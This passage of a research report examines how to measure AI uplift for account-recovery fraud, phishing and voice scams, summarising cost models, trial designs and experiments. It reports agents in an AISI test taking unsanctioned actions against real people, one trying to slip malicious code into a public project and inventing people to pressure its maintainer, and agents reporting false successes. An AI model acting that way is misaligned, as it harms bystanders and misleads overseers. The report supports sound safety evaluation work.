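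Attackers can also buy access that someone else has obtained. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023) found criminals offering individual online accounts for $1 to $30. An attacker who could use any of those accounts has no reason to spend $500 or $225 on a new one. Access to a specific person's email costs more. The services in *Hack for Hire* that mounted serious attacks charged $100 to $400, and the researchers paid only for successes. A fair baseline is the cheapest existing way to get the same kind of account, which may not be the manual version of the AI attack. Prices are only a rough guide to the baseline cost, since they include the seller's profit and may differ from what buyers actually pay.

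Lower costs widen the range of people worth attacking. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) makes this argument about companies that have spent little on security because they assumed nobody would bother to attack them. Herley's analysis shows how the same could happen to individuals. If one person in 10,000 is a profitable victim, an attacker who needs one success in 20 attempts to break even must find a sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. Few signs are that informative. If AI cut the cost of an attempt to a tenth, the attacker would need only one success in 200, and a sign about 50 times as common would be enough.

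### How much uplift is material?

Researchers should decide what counts as "materially" cheaper before they see the results, because afterwards they can easily justify calling almost any ratio large or small. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend designing each study around the smallest uplift that would raise a safety concern, such as U ≥ 5. The uplift is material if its whole confidence interval lies above the threshold, and not material if the whole interval lies below. If the interval includes the threshold, the result is inconclusive, and Vaccaro and colleagues object to presenting it as evidence of safety.

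They do not explain why the threshold should be 5, and no single ratio would suit every attack. If attackers spent the same amount as before, an uplift of 5 would add 200 accounts a year to an attack that compromises 50, while an uplift of only 1.2 would add 200,000 to an attack that compromises a million.

A better threshold starts from the harm. Murray and colleagues estimate the expected annual harm from an attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the probability of success and the damage per success. They argue that people will find it easier to agree on a limit for expected harm than on a limit for what a model can do. If attackers' total spending and the damage per account stay the same, harm rises in proportion to uplift, and the threshold is:

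U = 1 + (largest acceptable increase in harm ÷ baseline harm)

For example, if an attack causes $20 million of harm a year and a regulator would accept at most $10 million more, the threshold is 1.5. The invented attack would therefore be material at an uplift of 2.2 but not at 1.1.

Total spending may not stay the same. Higher profits could attract new attackers, while a shortage of money mules could limit the number of thefts. Murray and colleagues' results show how hard these effects are to estimate. Their experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and attempts than about the chance of success, and the human experts' estimates of the added risk were sometimes more than ten times those of experts simulated by an AI model. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. Interpreting a cost ratio requires an estimate of harm, which is far less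 precise than the ratio itself, so it makes sense to publish the ratio with thresholds for several estimates of baseline harm.

### Attackers who want one particular account

An average cost may matter little to an attacker who wants a particular executive's or politician's account. A criminal who hopes to extort millions from a company will hardly care about saving $5.50 on a phone call. Heiding and colleagues exclude espionage, sabotage and politically motivated attacks from their economic analysis because their payoff is not money.

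Cost alone is a poor measure of uplift for the most valuable accounts. For these, researchers should compare the chances of getting in with and without AI, as a ratio, within the number of attempts the service allows and on a budget large enough not to be a constraint. With a 2% chance per attempt and five independent attempts, an attacker would succeed 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.98^5), even if the attempts were free. If AI raised the chance per attempt to 10%, the attacker would succeed 41% of the time.

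Cost matters much more for the many people who have something worth stealing but have never been worth attacking individually. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which might occasionally open a bank account, though finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than it would earn. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, effort on individual victims is profitable only when a few people have very high value and the attacker can see who they are. Herley counts researching the answers to recovery questions as this kind of per-victim effort.

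Carlini and colleagues expect language models to weaken this protection by making it affordable to tailor attacks to many people. This would lower c in the formula for targeted attacks, but the drop is clear only if researchers calculate cost per compromised account separately for each class of target. Suppose attackers make 990 routine attempts that cost $4.50 each with or without AI, and ten carefully researched ones whose cost AI reduces from $200 to $20 each. If success rates do not change, the uplift is 10 for the researched attempts but only 1.4 for all 1,000 attempts pooled.

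## Designing a fair test of AI uplift

The cost formula requires success rates and costs, both with and without AI. Researchers can measure or approximate them in four ways.

| Design | What researchers supply | What they measure | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert grading of model answers | Questions a fraudster might ask and a scoring guide | How usable the answers are | Whether a model gives help that is hard to find elsewhere |
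| Agents alone in a sealed replica | A copy of the service, invented accounts and a spending limit | Accounts taken over, time and cost | Whether AI can complete the attack with little or no human help |
| Randomised trial of people | Comparable groups with and without AI, and a safe target | Differences in success, time and cost | How much access to AI changes what people achieve |
| Authorised test of a live organisation | Permission, monitors and strict limits | Which defences hold, and what the attempt cost | Whether the attack works against one organisation's real defences |

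### Grading what a model writes

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much useful help models give with three kinds of fraud, one of which was identity theft, including account takeover. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They wrote fixed series of 12 questions, two for each of six stages of a fraud, and had law enforcement and policy experts check the scenarios. Each answer from the 14 models received one score from 1 to 6 for how close it came to ready-made attack material, and another for how far it went beyond what a web search would find.

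Grading by a model made it practical to score 20,088 answers. The researchers first compared the model's scores with those of human experts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the experts about ready-made material was 0.72, compared with 0.85 among the experts.

This design is biased mainly because nobody acts on the answers. A script can look ready to use and still fail in the first minute of a helpdesk call. Experts also judged how the answers compared with web search without anyone doing the searches, which Mai and colleagues list as a limitation. Their questions didn't adapt to the answers, which made models easier to compare but was less like real use. They tested only text, so their results don't apply to cloned voices or fake faces.

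Expert grading doesn't require deceiving anyone, but it still poses an ethical problem because the highest-scoring answers, collected in one place, amount to a manual for fraud. The design suits quick screening of new models, though it doesn't produce a success rate for the cost formula.

### Agents alone in a sealed replica

Researchers can build a copy of a recovery system, fill it with invented accounts and have an AI agent try to take over the accounts. They can repeat the test hundreds of times and count the successful takeovers.

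Testers can copy a reset page exactly, but to simulate a helpdesk they need someone to answer the phone. The cheapest substitute for a person is another model. The wide differences between the assistants in He and colleagues' simulations suggest that the choice of model could determine the result.

The replica also has to be sealed off from real people and systems. In July 2026, AISI tested agents on a simulated network while giving them open internet access and switching off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused, and AISI found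 no resulting harm. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the challenge had no solution within the rules, but agents with the right instructions also overstepped.

An agent told to deceive support staff could easily end up contacting real ones. Its email and phone lines should therefore connect only to other parts of the replica, and someone should watch each run live. AISI paused its highest-risk tests after the incident. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), AISI resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs its tests.

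Agents can also distort the statistics by using what earlier agents left behind, because the runs are then not independent. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tested agents on hacking challenges for the research organisation RAND and saw one model exploit progress that a different model had left on the target. Some of AISI's agents similarly reused accounts that earlier agents had set up. Researchers therefore need to restore the replica to its starting state before each run.

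### Randomised trials of people

A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure uplift because it assigns people by chance to work with or without AI, so the groups should differ systematically only in that respect. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 157 participants of different skill levels, half of whom had access to AI models. The researchers recorded who completed each hacking challenge, how far the others got and how long they took.

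The main bias comes from who takes part. Researchers can't recruit criminals, so they use students or professionals, who may give up sooner than someone with money at stake. Participants may also use AI badly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that models working alone often did better on biology questions than novices using them. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues want every trial to include a third condition in which the AI works alone. Without it, researchers could mistake the participants' inexperience for a limit of the model.

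Deceiving the people who take the calls raises an ethical problem. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) reports an experiment that avoided it. With an ethics board's approval, volunteers gave written consent, were randomly assigned to one of three conditions, and watched a video of a simulated fraudulent call. But watching a call is easier than handling one while other customers wait. For a more realistic test, researchers could ask helpdesk employees to agree in advance to receive some test calls over several weeks, without knowing which calls are tests. Employees who expect tests might be more careful than usual, so the measured success rates for attackers could be too low. Managers should not see individual employees' results.

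### Authorised tests of a live organisation

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten cybersecurity professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. The university gave permission, an ethics board approved the study and the professionals consented to being recorded. A researcher watched every agent session and could stop it immediately, while the university's IT staff monitored the network.

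This was more realistic than any replica, but the IT staff knew about the test and let through flagged actions that they would normally have blocked. The professionals also had only about ten hours each, whereas commercial tests usually last a week or two. A result from one organisation may not apply to another.

The study's safety rules are a bigger obstacle to testing account recovery. They prohibited phishing, deceiving people and locking accounts, and they put outside companies off limits. These rules protect bystanders, but they also exclude most of what a recovery test has to examine. A live test would therefore need specific permission to deceive consenting staff, and should use only accounts created for it. A service can't give permission on behalf of the phone carriers and email providers that deliver its recovery codes, so those companies would have to agree separately or stay outside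 the test.

### Passive targets and weak elicitation

A test target that doesn't respond to attacks makes attackers look more dangerous than they are. AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of success per attempt. It gets in 87% of the time (1 − 0.98^100) against a replica that allows 100 independent attempts, but only 9.6% of the time against a service that blocks it after five.

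A replica without detection probably overstates AI uplift, because large numbers of similar automated attempts are easier to detect than a few varied human ones. The error would cancel out of the uplift ratio only if the replica inflated success by the same factor with and without AI.

Testers can make the opposite error through weak elicitation, which means failing to get a model's best performance. Lin and colleagues ran GPT-5 in five different agent programs. It outperformed five of the ten professionals in the researchers' own program, outperformed two in another, and scored below all ten in a third. It found nothing in the other two, in one case because it refused the task. When the researchers gave their own agent hints about four weaknesses it had missed, it found each one at least once, which showed that it had the technical skill to exploit them but needed help spotting them.

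A study can easily make both errors, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Some results are still informative. If a strongly elicited agent with a large budget repeatedly fails against a passive replica, it would probably also fail against a defended service. If a weakly elicited agent succeeds against working defences, the danger is real, and better elicitation could only increase it. Success against a passive target or failure by a poorly elicited agent is much harder to interpret.

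### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 5% of attempts succeed without AI, and researchers want to find out whether AI raises this to 10%. If each participant makes one attempt, the number needed in each group is:

n = (a + b)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

Here p is the success rate without AI and q the rate with it. Setting a = 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and b = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power. This gives:

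n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 430

Vaccaro and colleagues ask for 95% power because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. That raises the required sample size to about 715 people per group.

Most trials are much smaller. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about trials of this kind and found a median of 110 participants per trial. A trial with 110 people split between two groups would have only about a one-in-six chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. Fewer than 50 people per group would be enough to detect a much larger rise, from 5% to 25%, with 80% power.

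*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows that a null result from a small trial can leave a wide range of effects possible. In the trial of 153 novices, 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without completed the main sequence of laboratory tasks. The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters, or more than doubled it. The trial could rule out an uplift of 5, the example threshold that Vaccaro and colleagues use, but not an uplift of 2.

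Recruiting more people is expensive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of weapons-related knowledge, invited over 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams. It had three groups and four subject areas, so an even split would leave about 44 teams for each combination.

Recovery trials can use fewer participants because each person can make many attempts. Attempts by the same person tend to be similar, so ten attempts by one person provide less information than one attempt by each of ten people. If each person makes ten attempts and the correlation between them is 0.1, the required number of attempts grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 820 per group, which 82 people could make. A similar correction applies when the same employee answers several of the calls.

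### Problems specific to AI

Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, an AI model may change during the study. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model in a cybersecurity study began refusing more requests after an update, and the team could no longer use the earlier version. If an update reaches all participants at once, the trial measures the effect of a changing product. If it reaches some before others, people in the same group are using different tools. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee researchers a fixed version for the length of a study.

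People in the control group may use AI anyway. Hong and colleagues blocked it on the study's laptops and network, but 4 of the 76 controls reported occasionally using it to help them study. Leaving those four out did not change the conclusions, but wider cheating would. In the sample-size example, if one in five controls secretly used AI and benefited as much as the AI group, the control group's success rate would rise from 5% to 6%. The measured uplift would fall from 2 to 1.67, and the trial would need about 720 people per group instead of 430. Besides blocking and monitoring, practitioners suggest an amnesty after the trial, in which participants can admit to cheating without losing pay or facing any other penalty.

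The "without AI" condition is also becoming harder to define. A comparison with older tools alone measures the total effect of AI, while a comparison with the AI people already use measures what a new model adds. Paskov and colleagues warn that if researchers keep updating the baseline, each new model may seem to add little while the total effect grows large. Researchers can avoid this by reporting both comparisons.

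Participants' skill with AI varies too. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training before assigning them to groups, and the weapons-knowledge team tried to balance previous experience across its groups. Training makes the groups easier to compare, but it also changes what the trial measures. A trial of typical users estimates what people can do with AI now, while one with well-trained users is a better guide to what they may do after more practice.

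Participants know whether they have AI, and their expectations may affect how hard they try. In recovery tests, researchers can reduce similar bias among the employees who judge the claims by not telling them which callers had AI help.

### What a test of recovery and identity checks should specify

**Accounts and identities.** Each account should belong to an invented person and have enough history, such as known devices and old contact addresses, for the service's risk checks to use. The service might treat a new, empty account unusually. The test should not use real customers' data, and any forged document should come from a laboratory with legal authority to make it, as in the Homeland Security rally.

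The replica's defences should limit attempts, flag suspicious devices, impose any waiting period and send warnings as the real service does. Someone also has to play the account's owner and react to the warnings after a realistic delay, because the warnings would look useless if nobody responded to them.

People who really have lost access to their accounts should go through the same process, mixed in with the attackers, so that the test also measures how often honest claims are rejected. Honest claims should far outnumber false ones, as they do in practice, or staff will become unusually suspicious.

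**Outcomes by stage.** Researchers should record how many attempts get the recovery request accepted, pass the identity check, change the credentials and keep control of the account after the owner has had time to respond. The final success rate alone can hide progress at earlier stages. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps but did no better overall. Researchers should use the service's own records to count successes, because agents often report successes that didn't happen. For example, only 55% of the findings from one of Lin and colleagues' agents were valid.

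The comparison group needs its ordinary tools and the same time and targets as the AI group. Mai and colleagues relied on experts' estimates of what a search would find, which shows why someone has to actually run this baseline.

Researchers should test models as the public gets them, the same models with safeguards off, and open-weight models. The difference between the first two shows how much the safeguards hinder an attacker. In Aguirre and colleagues' trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Results with safeguards off are also some indication of what anyone may soon be able to run. AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones on hacking tasks in 2025, and that the gap has since narrowed.

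**Costs.** Lin and colleagues' cheaper agent cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but the $18 covers only the fees for using the model. The full cost would also include the labour of building the agent, checking its false reports and intervening when it gets stuck. Sperisen and colleagues' agents, for example, needed a person to deal with stalled processes. The total should exclude safety monitors' wages, since an attacker wouldn't employ any monitors.

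Tests of AI uplift need repeating because their results go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and newer models have since beaten that trend. At that estimated rate, the length would have more than tripled between September 2025, when Aguirre and colleagues' trial began, and May 2026, when its results came out. When Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to newer agents, the agents solved all of them, including those that nearly all the human participants had failed. Trials with people are too slow to repeat for every model, but researchers could run one large trial, check how well the replica predicts its results, and then rerun only the replica as new models appear.

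### What to publish

A result is hard to use when the report leaves out too much about how the test was run. One practitioner complained to Paskov and colleagues that developers often don't report whether participants had a day or a week for a task. But too much detail could give attackers a tested method. Paskov and colleagues recommend deciding how much detail each audience needs, with advice from an independent board.

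For recovery tests, the public version can safely include the sample sizes, model versions, state of the safeguards, baseline, costs, false rejections and success rates for each broad class of check, with their uncertainty. Other researchers need more detail to verify the work. Mai and colleagues, for example, offer their questions, scoring guides and code to verified researchers on request. Only the tested service should receive recordings of successful calls, the exact wording that worked and details of the gap in its procedure. If a study covers very few services, even an average may reveal which one failed.

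Researchers should report any weakness they find to the affected service first. The university in Lin and colleagues' study fixed every weakness before publication, and AISI told the platform and the users involved before it described its incident. Some services will not act, as Lee and colleagues found after reporting the SIM-swap problem. If researchers and the service agree on a deadline in advance, the researchers can publish the general finding without waiting indefinitely. A contract can also stop the service from suppressing an embarrassing result.

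Lin and colleagues released their agent's code, arguing that defenders need such tools and that attackers could build similar ones anyway. That argument is weaker for an agent that deceives helpdesk staff. An administrator can use a network-testing tool to find a flaw and repair it within days, but retraining staff and changing a recovery procedure take much longer.

Secrecy also makes it easier for researchers to drop an unwelcome result or change the definition of success after seeing the data. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes keep a restricted register where researchers record their hypotheses, thresholds and methods before collecting data. Independent reviewers could then check the published findings against the original plan without making the method public.

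## What experiments on AI-assisted fraud and intrusion have found

No published experiment appears to have measured how much AI helps an attacker complete account recovery or pass remote identity verification. Researchers have tested AI on related tasks, such as advising on identity theft, breaking into computer systems, deceiving people by phone and writing phishing emails. Each experiment helps estimate part of the cost formula, but most of them tested models that newer ones have surpassed.

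### Advice on identity theft

Mai and colleagues asked 14 text models about identity theft, romance scams and the impersonation of chief executives, and got little practical help. On the six-point scale for ready-made attack material, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2, meaning the model refused or gave only general information. Only 5.6% scored 4 or more, the level at which a fraudster could use the answer immediately. On the scale for how far answers went beyond a web search, 67.5% scored 1 or 2.

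Answers to the identity theft questions, which could involve account takeover, scored an average of 1.17 for ready-made material when the questions stated a criminal purpose and 1.89 when they gave an innocent one. This was the widest gap of the three scenarios. Mai and colleagues suggest that the models recognised openly criminal technical requests but were less cautious when the same requests were presented as security research. Even with an innocent purpose, the average answer scored just below the level for general information.

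Two of the 14 models were open-weight models that had lost their safeguards through further training. They gave ready-to-use material in 22.5% of their answers, four times the overall rate. AISI's summary for general readers, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, attributes the most serious help almost entirely to open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. The paper's figures don't support this for the two retrained models alone. The researchers ran several models at more than one reasoning setting, which made about 30 configurations, two of which were the retrained models. If every configuration answered the same number of questions, those two gave about a quarter of the answers that scored 4 or more (0.225 × 2/30 ÷ 0.056 ≈ 0.27). The other 12 models, some of them also open-weight, gave the rest.

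The low scores mostly reflect the models' safeguards rather than their ability. Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model with its safeguards removed, had the highest average score for ready-made material, while the far more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest. Mai and colleagues found no tendency for larger or newer models to score higher, but among the six models that could reason at length, longer reasoning was associated with more help. A strong open-weight model without safeguards might therefore give much better help than any model tested. The researchers tried only basic ways of getting round safeguards and expect more determined attempts to succeed more often.

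Attackers who target account recovery seldom lack advice. In Lee and colleagues' test of phone carriers, for example, most of the effort was time on the phone, which a written answer doesn't reduce. Mai and colleagues gave their top two grades to answers that built a tool to do the work, either with a person supervising or with almost no human direction. Very few answers earned these grades, and the researchers considered models of the time incapable of this kind of autonomy.

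### People with chatbots and agents on their own

The randomised trial by Aguirre and colleagues at RAND, which AISI commissioned, tested what people could do with AI advice. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the 157 participants attempted three attack chains, each a linked series of hacking challenges. The half with AI used leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as chatbots.

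Most differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technically skilled participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

An 18-point gain would matter if real, but the trial was too small to establish it. If half of the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not, and the 95% margin of error on the difference would be roughly 20 points either way. The result would then be compatible with both no effect and a gain of nearly 40 points.

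Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give them enough basic skill or motivation to carry on. Novices who completed a challenge finished 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, although neither result was statistically significant. These ratios cover only people who finished, so they understate the time AI saved if it helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have given up.

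In a three-day hacking contest, by contrast, experienced teams were much more productive with AI, while less skilled teams did worse with it. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that 120 teams in the contest, run by the training company Hack The Box, used AI agents and 958 did not. The teams with AI may have differed from the others in more than their tools, so the contest is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomised trial. Using an agent well may also take more skill than asking a chatbot for an explanation.

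Solving the RAND challenges took less skill by April 2026, when Sperisen and colleagues gave them to a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and the model fees totaled less than $20. Its instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. People in the trial had eight hours and a chatbot, and nearly all failed the harder challenges.

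The two RAND results don't contradict each other, because they answer different questions. The trial compared people who had a chatbot with people who didn't. The follow-up had no participants or control group, and measured what an agent could do almost alone. A chatbot's advice helps only if the person understands it, applies it correctly, works out what went wrong and keeps going. An agent does the work itself and can try again within seconds. Refusals also slowed half of the trial participants who had AI.

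The agents in the follow-up also used models about eight months newer than those in the trial, which were available in August 2025. Because RAND changed both the models and how it used them, the two studies can't show how much each change contributed. Running the 2025 models as agents, or giving people the 2026 models as chatbots, would help separate the effects.

The harder chains would trigger Vaccaro and colleagues' "novel-capability flag" because almost nobody succeeded without AI. The $20 figure is a little low because it excludes human oversight and because one model built on another's progress.

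Little in either study applies to recovery desks. The targets were passive, and Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need active defenders. Hacking challenges are also designed to be solvable, whereas a recovery process may have no flaw that software alone can exploit. The attacker would then still need the owner's mailbox, the owner's phone number or a person who believes a false story. The speed of change does carry over. Within a year, a long task that had been out of reach for most people could be done for a few dollars in fees.

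### AI callers

Phone calls are closer to how attackers defeat account recovery. An attacker may call an employee who can reset the account, or call the owner and ask for a recovery code. Experiments with AI callers have mostly tested deception of the owner, although the earliest experiment did not include the deception itself.

Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, gave GPT-4o a voice and a web browser and had it attempt five types of scam, five times each. It succeeded in 9 of the 25 attempts (36%). A researcher played a deliberately credulous victim in each call, and Fang and colleagues say they did not test persuasion. The 36% therefore measures how often the agent could hear details correctly and operate a website during a conversation. For many of the scams, most failures came from mishearing.

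The success rate ranged from 20% to 60% by type of scam, but each type was tried only five times, so a 20% rate means one success. Even the overall success rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 57%.

Fang and colleagues put the average cost at under $0.75 per successful scam, but they counted only the fees for calls that succeeded, and an attacker also pays for failed calls. If those cost as much as successful calls of the same type, the total is about $1.80 per success. That is still very cheap, but it assumes a victim who has already agreed to cooperate. The study matters historically because it showed that one fairly simple program could hold the conversation and use the stolen details at the same time.

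In *Sounds Vishy*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI caller could persuade people to reveal sensitive information. The caller, built on GPT-4 Turbo, phoned 240 recruits who were playing employees of an invented company and had information to protect. It got sensitive information from 52% of them. The share was 77% among those who had received no warning about such calls and 33% among those who had received the most explicit warning.

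Each successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on the warning. Multiplying each cost by its success rate gives about $0.38 per call in both cases, so the cost per success differed only because people gave in at different rates. At a helpdesk where 2% of calls succeeded, the same $0.38 per call would become $19 per success. An earlier version of this study appeared in 2024 as *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*.

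This experiment is the closest of these to a helpdesk call, because the person answering was acting as an employee with rules to follow. But the recruits were protecting invented information for a fictional employer, and the caller wanted them to reveal something, not to change who could sign in to an account. Figueiredo and colleagues warn against extrapolating the rates to real life. They also tested no human callers. A person reading from a script might also have persuaded 52% or more, so the experiment gives a cost with AI but doesn't measure uplift.

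### AI voices against human ones

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) did include human voices, along with six AI voice systems, some of them from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Each of 4,100 US adults heard or read one call, assigned at random from 37 versions, and said whether they would do what the caller asked. The fraudulent calls used five pretexts. Four of the eight authors work at Meta.

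Across the five pretexts, 16.5% of participants said they would or might comply. The most effective call used a cloned voice and posed as a sister in trouble, and 36.1% of those who heard it said they would or might comply. The odds were 5.33 times those for a call that claimed to come from a payment card company, which implies a rate of roughly 10% for the card company call. The rate for a call posing as email account support did not differ significantly from the rate for the card company call.

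The two least effective pretexts are the most relevant to account recovery, because a caller who wants a recovery code has an obvious reason to pose as the company that sent it. Appeals on behalf of a relative or a charity are better suited to getting a payment. The headline figure of 36% therefore overstates the danger to accounts, at least for calls like these from a stranger.

The best AI voices were about as persuasive as the human ones, and sometimes slightly more so. A caller's perceived persuasiveness predicted compliance better than anything else the researchers measured, whether or not the participant thought the voice was human. Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main current risk is cheap automation, and find no sign yet of superhuman persuasion.

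Participants correctly identified AI voices about 70% of the time but recognised human voices as human only 24% to 46% of the time. If helpdesk staff judged voices as these participants did, a helpdesk that told them to refuse any caller who sounded artificial might turn away many genuine customers.

Heiding and colleagues estimate that a fraudster who paid human callers US wages would lose $27 an hour. Three of the AI voices would also lose money, and the other three would earn $1 to $3 an hour. They put the development cost at about $16,120, as in the email trial. One phone line using a profitable voice day and night would take 226 to 655 days to recover that cost. A hundred lines would take two to seven days, if later calls were as profitable as the first and nobody blocked them.

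There are good reasons to distrust a margin of $1 to $3. Participants said what they would do about a call that was not addressed to them, and nobody asked them for a real code or payment. The measured compliance rate could therefore be too high or too low, because a frightened person may comply with a request they would reject in a survey. Counting "unsure" as compliance can only push the rate up, because some unsure people would hang up or ring the company back on its published number. The recordings were also fixed, so the experiment did not test whether an AI caller could answer a sceptical question.

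Using US wages also favours AI. The figures in the email trial imply a US wage of about $34.50 an hour. If the voice study assumed a similar wage, a loss of $27 an hour means that a human caller brought in about $7.50 an hour before wages. A caller paid $2 an hour would then make the fraudster a profit of $5.50 an hour, more than any of the AI voices, which fits Heiding's comment that such a worker would still be more profitable. A human caller would be as profitable as the best AI voice at a wage of about $4.50 an hour.

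The study therefore shows no financial gain for a criminal group that switches from cheap human callers to these AI voices. AI might still appeal to someone who can't recruit and manage a call centre, or who needs callers in a language that cheap workers don't speak. Any fall in the price of AI voices would also make them more attractive, since a saving of even $3 an hour would double the profit from the best voice.

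### Phishing emails

The email trial by Heiding and colleagues recorded what people did, so it avoids the problem of hypothetical answers. The 101 participants had signed up, mostly through university flyers and mailing lists, for what they thought was a study of targeted marketing emails. The researchers sent each of them one of four kinds of email and recorded who clicked the link:

| Email | Share who clicked |
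|---|---|
| Ordinary scam email from an online database | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written entirely by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

The trial gives strong evidence that a personalised email works better than an ordinary scam email, but much weaker evidence that AI matches human experts. Each group had about 25 people, so the 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups with rates near 54% is about 28 percentage points either way. The AI emails could therefore have been considerably better or worse than the experts' without the trial detecting it.

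The AI also researched each target from public sources and produced an accurate profile in 88% of cases. The models never refused to do this research. The profiling result may be the more important one for account recovery, since some helpdesks still accept facts about a person as proof of identity. However, participants had told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, which made them easier to identify. Public information about someone's career also doesn't include details such as an account number or the date of the last payment.

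University volunteers may not represent other people. Mai and colleagues describe a later experiment by Heiding and Lermen, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2026), in which AI-written phishing emails deceived 11% of older volunteers. The emails and their personalisation may also have differed between the experiments, so the gap between 11% and 54% is weak evidence of how age affects susceptibility.

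Heiding and colleagues report that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable in large campaigns. This ratio of profits can become very large when the baseline profit is close to zero, and it is meaningless when the baseline is a loss, as it was for human experts at US wages in several of the study's scenarios. The costs per click calculated earlier from the same data are a more stable measure.

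At those costs, AI is cheaper even where wages are low, and Heiding has said that AI email costs less than employing scammers in lower-income countries. Phone calls are different because a voice system has to run for the whole conversation, and most conversations earn nothing.

None of these people lost an account. The link led to a survey, and the researchers didn't ask for a password, so the trial didn't measure any of the steps between clicking a link and taking control of a mailbox.

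### How far the models have moved on

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are the strongest public models in late 2026, and they have surpassed every general-purpose model used in these experiments. The email trial is an extreme case because its emails were already more than a year old when the journal version came out in February 2026. An early version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, had appeared in December 2024.

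| Experiment | Strongest models tested | Comparison without AI | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 | Experts' judgement only | A usable answer |
| Aguirre and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | Randomised control group | A completed hacking challenge |
| Sperisen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | None | A completed hacking challenge |
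| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4o | None | A completed scam on a cooperative victim |
| Figueiredo and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | None | Information disclosed in a role-play |
| Heiding and colleagues (voice) | Six voice systems | Human voices | An answer of "yes" or "unsure" |
| Heiding and colleagues (email) | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human experts | A click |

The 54% click rate and the solved hacking challenges are still informative, because a newer model with the same freedom to act should do at least as well as the older ones did. Results in which an old model failed for lack of ability may no longer hold. GPT-4o's trouble hearing passwords in 2024 is poor evidence about any voice system today, and the RAND trial's finding that people with chatbots rarely completed the harder chains was out of date within months.

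Refusals don't follow this pattern, because a newer model may be more capable but refuse more often, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Kassianik and colleagues' test. The share of low-scoring answers, 88.5% in the AISI study, could therefore have risen or fallen since then for the leading models. Refusals matter less than ability for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain them. The two retrained models in the AISI study were both small.

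The share of people who comply with an AI caller may also fall as such calls become familiar, or rise as customers get used to companies whose real support lines are automated. If researchers repeated the voice study with new voices and new participants, they would also need to play some of the old recordings to separate the effect of the new voices from changes in how people respond.

### The missing recovery test

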